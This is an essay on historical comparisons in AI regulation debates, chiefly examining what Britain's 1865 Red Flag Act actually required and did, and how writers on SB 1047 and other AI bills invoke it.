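# The Red Flag Act and other historical comparisons in the debate over AI regulation

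## How a historical comparison works in an argument about regulation

In 1865 the British Parliament passed the Locomotives Act, which required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Opponents of new laws on artificial intelligence cite this act to argue that frightened legislators restrict useful machines in their first years. They add that if a country regulates AI early, the industry will develop elsewhere.

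The Red Flag Act is one of many historical comparisons in the debate over AI regulation. Others include steamboat boilers, medicines, air crashes, bank examiners, the atomic bomb and the early internet, and many of the people who use them want stricter rules. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI itself, including a brain, a demon, the new electricity and a weapon of mass destruction. The choice of comparison can influence a debate before anyone has made an argument. For example, comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms did much to shape early public discussion of nanotechnology.

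### The parts of the argument

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity of relations, in which the same relations hold within two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Someone who compares AI regulation to the Red Flag Act is therefore claiming that legislators today stand in the same relation to language models as legislators in 1865 did to traction engines.

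The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the bare form. One case resembles another in certain known respects; the first case has some further feature; therefore the second has that feature too, or something like it. In arguments about regulation the source case is the earlier technology or law, and the target case is the present question, such as whether to pass an AI law. The red flag argument then runs like this:

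1. Road vehicles in 1865 were a new and powerful technology that frightened people, and so is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.
2. Parliament restricted the vehicles severely, and Britain fell behind in making cars.
3. A country that restricts frontier AI severely will therefore fall behind in AI.
4. So legislators should vote the AI bill down.

In step 2, the lag comes after the law, but step 3 follows only if the law caused the lag. Step 4 depends on a judgement that losing ground in AI would be worse than whatever the bill would prevent. Historical evidence cannot establish that, so someone who disagrees could accept the first three steps and still vote for the bill.

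The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between the cases, such as the technology being new in both. Vertical relations hold within a single case, here between the law and its effects. Speakers tend to dwell on horizontal relations because resemblances are vivid and easy to list, but the conclusion depends at least as much on the vertical ones.

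The strength of a comparison depends on whether the similarities bear on the conclusion, so it can't be measured by counting resemblances and subtracting differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for inferences by analogy. In British negligence law, for example, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable in 1932 to a customer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, since the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair had caused a lift to fall. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane has far more in common with a lift than a bottle of ginger beer has, but liability depended on whether the injured person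 could have checked for the danger.

How strong a comparison must be also depends on the conclusion drawn from it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose they had inhabitants. An analogy as weak as his can justify considering an idea, but showing that an AI law modelled on an old one would work, or would do damage, takes much more.

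### What people use comparisons for

Some writers mention an old technology without making the four-step argument. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that writers use the nuclear comparison for several purposes, most of which do not depend on a close resemblance between nuclear technology and AI.

A historical comparison has to be closest when it is used to argue for copying an institution. The case for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, depends on AI sharing the features of nuclear technology that make inspection possible. Lawmakers also borrow in less obvious ways. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) identifies three borrowed models in the European Union's AI Act, which treats AI systems partly as products that must pass a conformity check, partly as infrastructure within regulated sectors,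 and partly as intermediaries that must disclose information. Each model fits AI only in part. Product safety law, for example, can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

A historical comparison requires less similarity when it is used as a warning. The two technologies may differ in most ways, as long as the past policy failed for reasons that could recur. Hatz goes further and argues that researchers can learn from the differences themselves, for example by working out why a measure that succeeded with nuclear weapons would fail with AI.

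Comparisons also supply vocabulary. "Arms race", "deterrence" and "non-proliferation" came into AI policy from the Cold War, along with a body of theory. Borrowed words can lead people to accept answers to questions that nobody has argued. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, observed that calling the network an "information superhighway" implied public funding and federal regulation, whereas calling the same network the "World Wide Web" suggested that it had grown by itself and lay beyond regulation.

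Some writers use history to make a bold proposal easier to take seriously. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but anyone who now proposes international control of the most advanced AI can answer the charge of naivety by pointing out that governments once discussed something just as drastic.

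The red flag comparison also lends itself to ridicule, which is not on Hatz's list, perhaps because she reviewed research and policy papers rather than speeches. A speaker can call a bill "a red flag act for AI" without showing that it resembles the law of 1865 or that the law did any harm. The listener pictures a man walking ahead of an engine and associates the bill's supporters with him. This is hard to rebut because the speaker has stated no premise to dispute.

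### Regulating before the effects are known

The target case also has difficulties, starting with its name. Some definitions of frontier AI include danger. The one Hatz cites, for example, covers highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety. A plainer definition, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, leaves open whether those models are dangerous, which is usually the point in dispute. The word "frontier" is itself a comparison, since it suggests wild country with opportunity, danger and little law.

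Legislators have to define which AI models a rule covers. One way is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one lets risky models through. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters just as much as regulating frontier models. Anyone who agrees with her will look for historical cases in the regulation of those industries rather than in the control of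 one dangerous invention.

Deciding when to regulate is harder still. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A government can cheaply change how a new technology develops, but does not yet know what its effects will be. Later the effects are plain, but industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

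Collingridge's dilemma partly explains why people argue about AI from history. Most of AI's effects are still to come, while those of steamboats and sleeping pills are on record. Comparing AI with an older technology therefore seems to offer knowledge of AI's effects before they happen, but it does so only if AI develops in a similar way, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

The precautionary principle is one answer to this ignorance. It holds that possible serious harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. In the mild version, which governments adopted for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. A stronger version places the burden of proof on the developer. In law, this becomes approval before release, which means a company may sell or use a product only after a regulator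 has accepted evidence that it is safe. Critics reply that delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug, and that a rule based only on the dangers of going ahead does not account for this harm. Opponents of precaution often cite the red flag story, while supporters often cite medicines that killed people before any regulator had reviewed them.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a middle position. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In Collingridge's terms, that means gathering knowledge while the technology is still easy to change. This approach seems sensible for harms that build up gradually, but much weaker against a harm that arrives all at once.

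### Four questions to ask of any comparison

A historical comparison can go wrong at several points, and four questions cover most of them:

1. Is the history right?
2. Did the rule cause the result?
3. Does AI share the features that mattered?
4. Does an equally apt case point the other way?

Checking the history means finding out what the law required, which machines it covered, whether anyone enforced it and how long it lasted. These details tend to get lost when politicians repeat an anecdote for decades. They matter even when the comparison is meant as ridicule, because a law that made sense in its day is a weak example of foolish regulation.

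The question about cause matches a condition Hesse set for analogies in science, that the links within the source case must be causal. This is hard to establish in history because there was no second Victorian Britain without the Act for comparison. The best historians can usually do is compare countries with different rules, or the years before and after a change in the law, and look for other explanations of the same result.

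Hesse also required that the target not be known to lack any essential feature of the source case. Differences between AI and any older technology are easy to find. AI is software, it changes quickly, and private companies lead its development. A difference weakens the comparison only if it affects whatever made the old rule succeed or fail. Proposals to copy an institution are most vulnerable on this point, while a warning may still hold.

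Speakers have least reason to raise the last question themselves. The Institute for Law & AI stresses that several analogies are always possible for a new technology, and that whoever proposes one hides the others. The argument in autumn 2026 over whether a federal AI law should override state laws shows how easily this happens. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a patchwork of rules had proved costly and self-defeating for other digital technologies, so Congress should override the states. Weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other organisations had also appealed to past experience in a letter to the Senate. They said experience with technology companies had proved that such companies must not set their own safety rules, and they asked for binding federal standards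 that would leave the states free to go further.

Both readings of the recent past could be true, since fifty sets of rules can be expensive and companies can be bad at policing themselves. If so, appealing to experience does not settle whether Congress should override the states, and each side needs an argument about AI in particular.

### AI laws and bills in December 2026

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI, and AEI describes their common ground as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, California's SB 53 makes developers disclose information, New York's RAISE Act combines incident reports with an oversight office, and Illinois adds outside audits. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for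 Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). No comparable federal law exists. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill that passes could be vetoed by the administration, which prefers light-touch regulation that leaves a new industry mostly to existing law and its own standards.

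## What the Red Flag Act required and what it did to British motoring

The Red Flag Act of 1865 was the second of four main laws on self-propelled road vehicles that Parliament passed between 1861 and 1896. It dealt with traction engines, which were steam engines on wheels that could haul wagons along a road and then drive a threshing machine or pull a plough at the farm. Karl Benz ran what historians generally accept as the first practical motor car in 1886, 21 years after the Act. The Act still covered petrol cars because its rules applied to every locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", as quoted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*.

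### The law of 1861

The traction engines MPs discussed in 1865 were up to nine feet wide and weighed up to 14 tons, and some country lanes were only twelve to fourteen feet across. The engines burned coal, had a tall chimney and let off steam in loud blasts, and much of the traffic they met was horse-drawn.

The Locomotive Act 1861, the first law on road steamers, was fairly friendly to them. It required at least two people to drive or conduct an engine, with one more if it pulled more than two wagons. The speed limit was 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. The Act also brought tolls on steam vehicles into line with those on horse-drawn ones. According to *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982), the number of road steamers then grew faster because they had legal recognition and their owners no longer paid discriminatory tolls.

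But the Act also let the Home Secretary restrict or forbid engines in any district where they caused danger or inconvenience. Local people complained, magistrates supported them, and by 1865 this power had become the main problem for engine owners.

### The bargain of 1865

Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, told the Commons on 26 April 1865 how he had used the power. He had never banned engines from a district, but in several cases he had confined them to certain hours, generally from ten or eleven at night until six or seven in the morning. According to Hansard, the official report of debates in Parliament, he called the engines "formidable affairs in narrow lanes" and said that fatal accidents had occurred, but he didn't say how many or describe any of them.

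A rule that allowed engines on the road only at night came close to a ban for farmers. Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, told the House of Lords that he would have to give up the engines if anyone enforced such hours on him, because it was very hard to get a machine into a field in the dark. The Earl of Hardwicke, moving the bill in the debate recorded in Hansard as *Second Reading*, said the restrictions had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable means of haulage.

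The bill was meant to ease restrictions on locomotives. Three MPs, Edward Holland, Sir Edward Dering and Sir John Hay, had introduced it that March, and its stated object in Hansard was to regulate locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". As Hardwicke presented it, the bill would abolish the Home Secretary's power and leave control in towns to local authorities. It also raised the ordinary size and weight limits from seven feet and 12 tons to nine feet and 14 tons.

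In return the owners accepted much stricter rules for driving. The speed limit fell to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. The crew rose from two to three, and one of them had to walk ahead to warn riders and help horses past. The driver could not sound his whistle or blow off steam on the road, and he had to stop if anyone with a horse raised a hand. Kinnaird's five miles would take 75 minutes at the new limit instead of 30 at the old one, but he could make the journey by day.

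MPs spent much of the April debate on how far ahead the walker should be. The bill required "not less than" 60 yards. One member wanted 100, because a carriage driving fast down a narrow lane could reach the engine before anyone could prevent an accident. Sir John Shelley replied that at 100 yards the man "might as well be in the next parish", and others feared the driver would not see his signals. Sir Baldwin Leighton thought a man allowed to stay near the engine would spend his time talking to the crew. The House voted 90 to 32 to change "not less" to "not more", and 73 to 35 to keep the figure of 60.

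The Act as passed says "not less than Sixty Yards", so somebody changed the wording back, most likely in the Lords select committee. The Earl of Carnarvon had complained to the peers that under "not more" the man could walk five or ten yards in front and be useless, and he then sat on the committee. The committee may also have added the flag, since nobody mentioned one in the Commons debate in April or in the Lords debate, and Carnarvon described a man who would signal with his hand.

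Several speakers doubted that the engines were dangerous. One MP, Wykeham Martin, had a certificate from the authorities in Rochester and Chatham that engines had used their narrow streets for seven years without an accident. Colonel Sykes spoke of a panic and said that roadside heaps of stones frightened horses more easily than engines did. Another MP, Warner, thought the public's real protection was the owners' liability for accidents, and Grey secured an amendment to protect injured people's right to sue. The Earl of Caithness had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats and said it had not frightened a single horse, though it had no doubt frightened many people, but he still thought it was a good idea to have a man in front.

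Acton Ayrton, the MP for Tower Hamlets in London, criticised the slow speeds most sharply. He wanted more control over engines in the capital, but he argued that the slower an engine went, the more it obstructed other traffic, and he "almost believed" that 10 miles an hour would be better in London than 2. His argument is sound arithmetically, since an engine takes 12 minutes to cover a mile at 5 miles an hour and half an hour at 2, and a nine-foot engine pulling wagons obstructs other traffic the whole time. No MP moved to change the speeds that day.

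### From the flag to 12 miles an hour

The flag lost support within a few years. In a June 1877 debate reported in Hansard, Colonel Chaplin called it a useless precaution and said witnesses had told a parliamentary committee that it frightened horses. Another speaker did not object to the flag but had heard that it was now often just a coloured rag on a little stick. Chaplin's bill would have replaced the flag with a red hatband bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters, which the other speaker dismissed as "mere playing".

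The Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878 removed the flag requirement from the national rules for England. A person still had to walk at least 20 yards ahead and help with horses if necessary, and the speed limits stayed the same. Counties could make byelaws, and some exceeded their powers by keeping the flag. West Sussex required one man with a flag in front of the engine and another behind it. *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (Worcester People and Places, 2023) includes a possibly apocryphal story that Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, infuriated the police by sending his young son ahead with an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil.

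A motorist of the early 1890s usually needed someone to walk ahead of the car, but no flag. The police enforced this rule unevenly. Evelyn Ellis drove a French-built Panhard from Southampton to Datchet and on to Malvern in July 1895, then tried unsuccessfully to provoke a prosecution. Three months later, magistrates at Farnham fined John Henry Knight, who had built a small petrol car, half a crown plus costs. In January 1896, a constable at Paddock Wood in Kent saw William Arnold's Benz pass his cottage at about eight miles an hour, set off after it and caught it half an hour later. The fines and costs came to more than £4, mostly costs. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) notes that the constable complained about the missing walker but did not mention a flag.

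The Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 created a class of "light locomotives" for vehicles that weighed under three tons unladen, towed no more than one vehicle and gave off no visible smoke or vapour in normal running. The older Acts no longer applied to them, apart from a few provisions such as those on tolls and bridges, so they did not need someone walking ahead or a crew of three.

The new speed limit is often confused because official documents give two different figures. Parliament settled on 14 miles an hour after a debate on 30 July 1896. The member who proposed it argued that the existing offence of furious driving would not work for cars, because policemen judged it by how hard the horse was working. According to Hansard, other MPs and the Central Chamber of Agriculture wanted 10, and an Irish member, Michael Flavin, suggested a figure halfway between the two. The House kept 14 as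 a maximum but let the Local Government Board set a lower figure.

The board lowered the limit before the Act came into force. Its order of 9 November 1896, printed in *The Motor Laws as They Exist*, set a limit of 12 miles an hour, with lower limits of 8 for vehicles from a ton and a half to two tons and 5 for heavier ones. The order took effect on 14 November, the same day as the Act, so the Act's limit of 14 miles an hour never applied in England and Wales. The limit was still 12 in 1902, when Wallace, in *Some Points of Law Affecting the Owners of Motor Vehicles*, compared it to the pace of an average horse.

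The times below show how long a 50-mile journey on country roads would have taken under each successive speed limit. They assume that the vehicle passed through no towns and travelled at the legal maximum throughout, though few traction engines could have sustained 10 miles an hour.

| Law | Limit in the country | Limit in towns | Person walking ahead | Time for 50 country miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
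| 1861 | 10 mph | 5 mph | None | 5 hours |
| 1865 | 4 mph | 2 mph | At least 60 yards, with a red flag | 12.5 hours |
| 1878 | 4 mph | 2 mph | At least 20 yards, with a flag only under some byelaws | 12.5 hours |
| 1896, light vehicles | 14 mph in the Act, 12 mph under the order | The same | None | About 3.6 hours at 14 mph, 4.2 at 12 mph |

On the day the Act came into force, about thirty vehicles set out from London for Brighton. Harry Lawson, a company promoter who had bought the British rights to Daimler's engine, organised the event, now known as the Emancipation Run. Enthusiasts still repeat the drive each year. National law had dropped the red flag requirement 18 years before the first run, but many people believe that the drive celebrates the end of the flag. Wallace made the same mistake in 1902, although he was a barrister and the chairman of the Automobile Club. Montgomery, in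 *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*, names two motoring writers who had corrected the story, one of them in 1957.

The 1896 Act exempted light vehicles from the law of 1865 but left it in force for heavy ones, although people often say the Act repealed it. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* lists rules of 1865 that still applied to heavy engines, including the speed limits, the ban on whistles and the duty to stop for a raised hand.

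### Whether railway and horse interests wrote the law

A popular account blames the Red Flag Act on businesses that feared competition. Marsden (2015), in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, attributes it to "intense lobbying" by the railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages. *The growth of motor traffic*, from Traffic in Towns, says Parliament first passed the Locomotive Acts to protect the railways from steam coaches.

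The debates of 1865 give little support to the claim that railway companies backed the act to keep steam off the roads. The sponsors presented the bill as a measure for farmers, and the peers who supported it talked about farmers and their fields. Its opponents thought it too lenient. Hansard reports that at the third reading in the Commons, a member named Greenwood tried to defeat the bill because it would let locomotives travel over every kind of road and do great damage. In the Lords, Carnarvon and Viscount Melville objected that it took away the Home Secretary's power, which they regarded as the best safeguard in the old law. Leaving the law of 1861 in place would have served the railway companies better, since by Hardwicke's account it had already nearly stopped the traffic.

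Steam coaches were also an odd thing to fear in 1865, since they had flourished only briefly in the 1830s and had almost disappeared by 1860. They did have powerful enemies in their day. One MP told the Commons in 1877 about a steam carriage that ran near Glasgow in 1834 or 1835. The road's trustees raised the tolls, and when that failed they covered the surface with broken stone, which shattered the wheels daily. By his account, the strain eventually burst the boiler and killed all the passengers. Early motorists blamed turnpike trustees, coach owners and railway companies for the failure of such ventures. The lobbying story may well have begun with those ventures, and people later applied it to the 1865 Act.

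The concerns of people who rode and drove horses helped shape the Act. Its rules on whistles, steam, raised hands and the walker all dealt with frightened horses on public roads. Landowners and ratepayers also objected that heavy engines damaged roads and bridges that other people paid to repair.

None of this rules out pressure behind the scenes, since lobbyists do not speak in debates. The origin of the 4 and 2 mph speed limits is especially unclear. They were in a bill whose sponsors wanted more engines on the roads. The sponsors may have offered low speeds to win over members who wanted to keep the Home Secretary's power, but this is a guess. The claim that the railways bought the law needs evidence from outside Parliament, such as company papers or letters, and the popular accounts don't offer any.

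### Whether the law cost Britain its car industry

Britain was certainly late to take up the car. According to Autocar, in 1895 it had no native car manufacturer and perhaps six cars, and was a decade behind France and Germany. Marsden quotes a writer who said the Act "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport" for more than a quarter of a century.

Use of road engines, the vehicles Parliament had in mind, grew under the Red Flag Act. In 1877 the MP Chaplin reported that all the manufacturers agreed use had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before. They had an interest in saying so, and another MP noted that 12 of the 15 witnesses before the committee of 1873 made or promoted the engines. But the growth continued. In *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, the economic historian Foreman-Peck writes that perhaps 8,000 threshing engines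 were moving about on British roads by the 1890s. A limit of 4 miles an hour was tolerable for these machines because they spent most of their time working in fields.

Passenger vehicles were different, because people had little reason to buy a carriage limited to walking pace. Foreman-Peck argues that the restrictions markedly reduced the incentive to invent in Britain until 1896. He reasons that a business will not develop a product for a market the law has nearly closed until it can see the customers, and by then firms in other countries are ahead. Parliament readily changed the law in 1896, soon after motorists began to campaign, but on this view the change did not undo the damage.

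Cars in French races reached speeds that British makers could not legally match at home. In June 1895 nine vehicles completed a 744-mile course at an average of 11.8 miles an hour, or about 63 hours of driving. At the British limit of 4 miles an hour, the same course would have taken 186 hours, with someone walking in front the whole way. By March 1900 the finishers in a 125-mile French race averaged 30.8 miles an hour, when the British limit was 12. Foreman-Peck thinks that even the reformed law still held British makers back.

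The harm was probably small, however, because no country had a practical car during the Act's first 21 years. Walter Hancock had run a steam omnibus in London for a few months in 1833, but vehicles of that kind were heavy and hard to steer. The light steam cars of the 1890s depended on better metals, rubber tyres and above all liquid fuel, so British engineers probably could not have built them in 1870 under any law. The Act probably did prevent some experiments. One MP said in 1877 that he hoped to see light passenger locomotives running at nine or ten miles an hour, but the law then in force would have made them pointless. If the law did keep Britain from developing a car industry, it did so mostly in the ten years from 1886 to 1896.

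The car was invented in Germany, but the authorities there were hostile to it. *An American and European Technological Difference* (Foreman-Peck, 2019) reports only 24 private motor vehicles on Berlin's register for 1900. Officials thought the railways provided all the transport the country needed. Mainz refused to let a company run motor cabs, and the annual safety checks on steam vehicles cost so much that they amounted to a ban. Yet Benz became the largest car maker in the world for a time, and still made 600 cars in 1900, because he could sell abroad. A hostile home market was therefore not enough to prevent a car industry. The comparison with Britain is imperfect, because the German states introduced their special rules from the 1890s, after the main inventions, whereas British inventors faced theirs from the start.

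France led in 1900 with about 5,800 cars, against 4,192 in the United States. Its government had tolerated road tests and most races, and it had the best roads in Europe, which a centralised state had built for control and defence. It also had a large export market in Britain, which charged no tariff on French cars. A 45 per cent tariff protected American makers, but they had only about 200 miles of paved road outside the cities. Differences like these would have given France some advantage even without the Act of 1865.

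British makers multiplied quickly once the law changed. Foreman-Peck counts the firms that entered car production between 1895 and 1904 as follows:

| Country | New car makers, 1895–1904 |
|---|---|
| United States | 630 |
| Britain | 334 |
| France | 322 |
| Germany | 94 |

The table is hard to reconcile with the idea that three decades of restriction had left Britain without the skills or the appetite to make cars, although it doesn't show how large the firms were, and many of the cars on British roads in 1902 were French. By 1929 Britain was one of the main car-producing countries, and the depression hurt its makers much less than it hurt most of their foreign rivals.

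Historians disagree about how much the law explains the British motor industry's slow start. Some date the industry's birth to 1896 and argue that the earlier Acts had stifled it. Others think the Red Flag Act was unimportant. They note that Britain's efficient steam engines and cheap coal gave engineers less reason to work on oil and gas engines, and that the large engineering firms failed to take up car making. They consider the most important cause to be a tradition that valued individual craftsmanship and technical quality over production methods and the market.

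Bad finance also harmed the industry after the law had changed. Lawson's companies bought up patents, hoping to control the whole industry. Veteran Car Run's *An interesting read unsound finance* recounts that John Scott Montagu, an MP and early motorist, told the Automobile Club in February 1900 that the patents of Lawson's British Motor Company had little or no value. He also criticised car firms for unsound finance and for having too few practical motorists on their boards. According to Foreman-Peck's later paper, safety law repressed the industry first and patents did so afterwards, which left much of the market to French imports.

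The timing of investment is some evidence that the law mattered. Lawson registered his British Motor Syndicate in November 1895, and the Daimler Motor Company followed two months later. Both came before the new Act, but after governments of both parties had taken up the reform, and investors seem to have been waiting for it. The law probably delayed British car making by several years and made it easier for French firms to take the early market. The evidence doesn't show that Britain permanently lost the industry because of it. The speed limit and the requirement that someone walk ahead made a car useless, but the flag itself can have done very little of the damage, because Parliament had dropped it eight years before Benz ran his first car.

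### Red flag laws in the United States

Some American states passed similar laws, also with steam engines and horses in mind. Vermont's 1894 law covered any "carriage, vehicle or engine propelled by steam" except road rollers. A person "of mature age" had to walk at least an eighth of a mile (220 yards) ahead and carry a red light at night. According to VTDigger's *Then Again* (2022), the first car in the state is thought to have been a steam car that a Burlington doctor bought in 1898. Other accounts have the legislature repealing the law after two years, which would mean that no car in Vermont was ever subject to it.

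Wisconsin's 1895 law, *An Act to regulate the propelling of steam engines on highways*, applied only at night. It required someone to go 20 to 30 rods (110 to 165 yards) ahead of a steam engine with "a good, clean, red lantern". A Maryland provision, printed in the Maryland State Archives' *Laws of Maryland*, required two men to accompany a traction engine, cause as little alarm to horses as possible and give riders and drivers all reasonable help. It did not require lights or flags.

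Farmers were on both sides of the question, as they had been in Britain. According to a Pennsylvania report of 1888, reprinted in Farm Collector, threshing crews had begun to move their engines between farms by road, and ordinary farm horses often would not pass them. The state legislature had received a draft law on the subject in 1885.

The best-known American story is also set in Pennsylvania, where a motorist who met nervous livestock supposedly had to stop, take the car apart as fast as possible and hide the pieces in the bushes. Jalopnik's *This Governor Vetoed America's Worst Automotive Law* says the legislature passed this rule unanimously in 1896 and the governor vetoed it. *Early (and Absurd) Pennsylvania Automobile Laws* traces the same demand to a farmers' society that opposed cars, and finds it unclear whether it ever became law. Even in Jalopnik's version the rule never took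 effect, so it can't have held back any drivers. Without the text of a bill or a veto message, the story is best classed as a legend, unlike the Vermont and Wisconsin laws, which were real but concerned steam engines.

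## The Red Flag Act as an argument against AI laws

Writers who cite the Red Flag Act against AI laws usually say more than that Britain restricted road vehicles and fell behind. They also explain how sensible people came to pass a law that now looks foolish. Their argument has four premises:

1. Lawmakers feared a technology they did not understand.
2. They wrote rules for its first, clumsy form.
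3. The technology improved, but the rules stayed in force after they had lost their purpose.
4. Countries with looser rules took the industry.

People who cite the Red Flag Act against AI laws conclude that a legislature writing detailed AI rules today will repeat Parliament's mistake. Their argument combines two complaints, that rules become obsolete and that they drive industry away. Either could be true without the other, because a country can keep its industry despite an obsolete rule and can lose companies over an up-to-date one.

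### Howell's two posts

Howell, who wants regulators to pay as much attention to the industries that use AI as to frontier models, has made the comparison twice for the American Enterprise Institute. In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), she presents the man with the flag as a classic case of the precautionary principle. She argues that people choose precautions against the harms they already know. Victorian regulators knew that a bolting horse was more dangerous the faster it went, so they slowed the car down too, although a trained driver had more control over a car than a coachman had over his horses. She suspects that European and American regulators are doing something similar with AI when they rely on risk management tools, which presuppose that a technology's consequences are known and its risks can be measured.

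AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) adds a psychological explanation. In 2002 Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described "attribute substitution", which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. According to Howell, red flag laws reflected this mistake and failed in three ways. They denied people faster travel, guarded against a danger mostly associated with horses, and kept the public from learning how to behave around fast vehicles. She sees the same risks if regulators treat systems like ChatGPT as older data tools. Engineers can manage the risks of the older tools by making them more precise, but even the developers of the newer systems cannot explain how those systems reach their results.

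Howell's psychological point may well be right, but the Red Flag Act is a poor example of it. Parliament was worried about frightened horses, a danger the new machine had created. Her broadband example is better. By her account, European regulators applied rules designed for telephone monopolies to broadband networks, and companies then invested less in rival fibre and cable.

Howell also says that many more people were harmed after the repeal because they did not expect vehicles to go fast, but she gives no figures. The new limit was about the pace of a horse, so people who had grown up among carriages were already used to avoiding traffic at that speed. Drivers who broke the limit might have surprised them, but showing this would require accident records.

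### SB 1047 and the law review note

In the United States, SB 1047, California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, drew the fullest comparison to the Red Flag Act. The bill covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and cost more than $100 million. The developer of a covered model would have had to assess its risks before release and be able to shut it down completely. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the law, and a public computing service called CalCompute would have helped start-ups and researchers who could not afford large-scale computing.

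The bill required developers to assess a model's risks, but they could release it without an official agreeing that it was safe. Critics still expected the bill to slow AI down. They said that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, and that fear of liability would stop developers from sharing their models openly. More than 140 machine-learning start-ups signed a letter from the investment firm Y Combinator that called the compute threshold arbitrary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

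*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Washington University Law Review, July 2026) compares the bill with the Red Flag Act at length. It is fairer to Parliament than most retellings because it acknowledges the fatal accidents and the narrow lanes. It argues that Parliament failed to foresee how the machines would change. MPs could have expected better brakes, lights and horns, but even experts in 1865 could not easily have predicted how small the machines would become. As a result, by the 1890s the same rules applied to a one-ton car and a fourteen-ton traction engine.

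The note finds another warning in the long argument over how far ahead of the vehicle the man should walk. It says a prudent legislature might have concluded from that argument "that it was in over its head". The note concludes that regulators who act too harshly and too early may do more harm than the technology would have done. It also repeats the warning from critics of SB 1047 that the bill's rigid definitions and heavy fines could slow AI development or move it abroad.

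The same note also argues that SB 1047 was too weak. Citing lessons from early steamboat and food laws, it objects that the bill let companies assess their own models and did not make them prove safety to a regulator. A law can be both burdensome and ineffective, so the two complaints are compatible. But the historical cases then do not settle whether California should have passed a stricter bill or none. The note ends by calling for expert, independent regulators and rules that adapt, which is an argument for a better AI law.

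*Boiler Wrecks* reports the view that the Red Flag Act made Britain lose its early lead in cars, but says in a footnote that proving this is beyond its scope. For its purposes, it is enough that people have held the view, at least until 2015. That would be enough for a study of opinion, but *Boiler Wrecks* also concludes that the Act's costs "far outweighed" its benefits and warns California on that basis. This conclusion depends on the Act having actually caused the damage.

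### The comparison in South Korea

South Korean newspapers use the comparison so often that it has become a stock phrase. Kim Jong-hwa, a reporter for the newspaper Asia Economy, wrote in 2020 that journalists and intellectuals who oppose a regulation cite the Red Flag Act more than any other case. Kim himself used "red flag" to mean simply a foolish law, and his targets had little to do with new technology. He attacked parliament for producing too many bills. One example was a proposal for "glass ceiling committees" that its sponsor had copied into the law of one public body after another, giving committees about 200 items to review.

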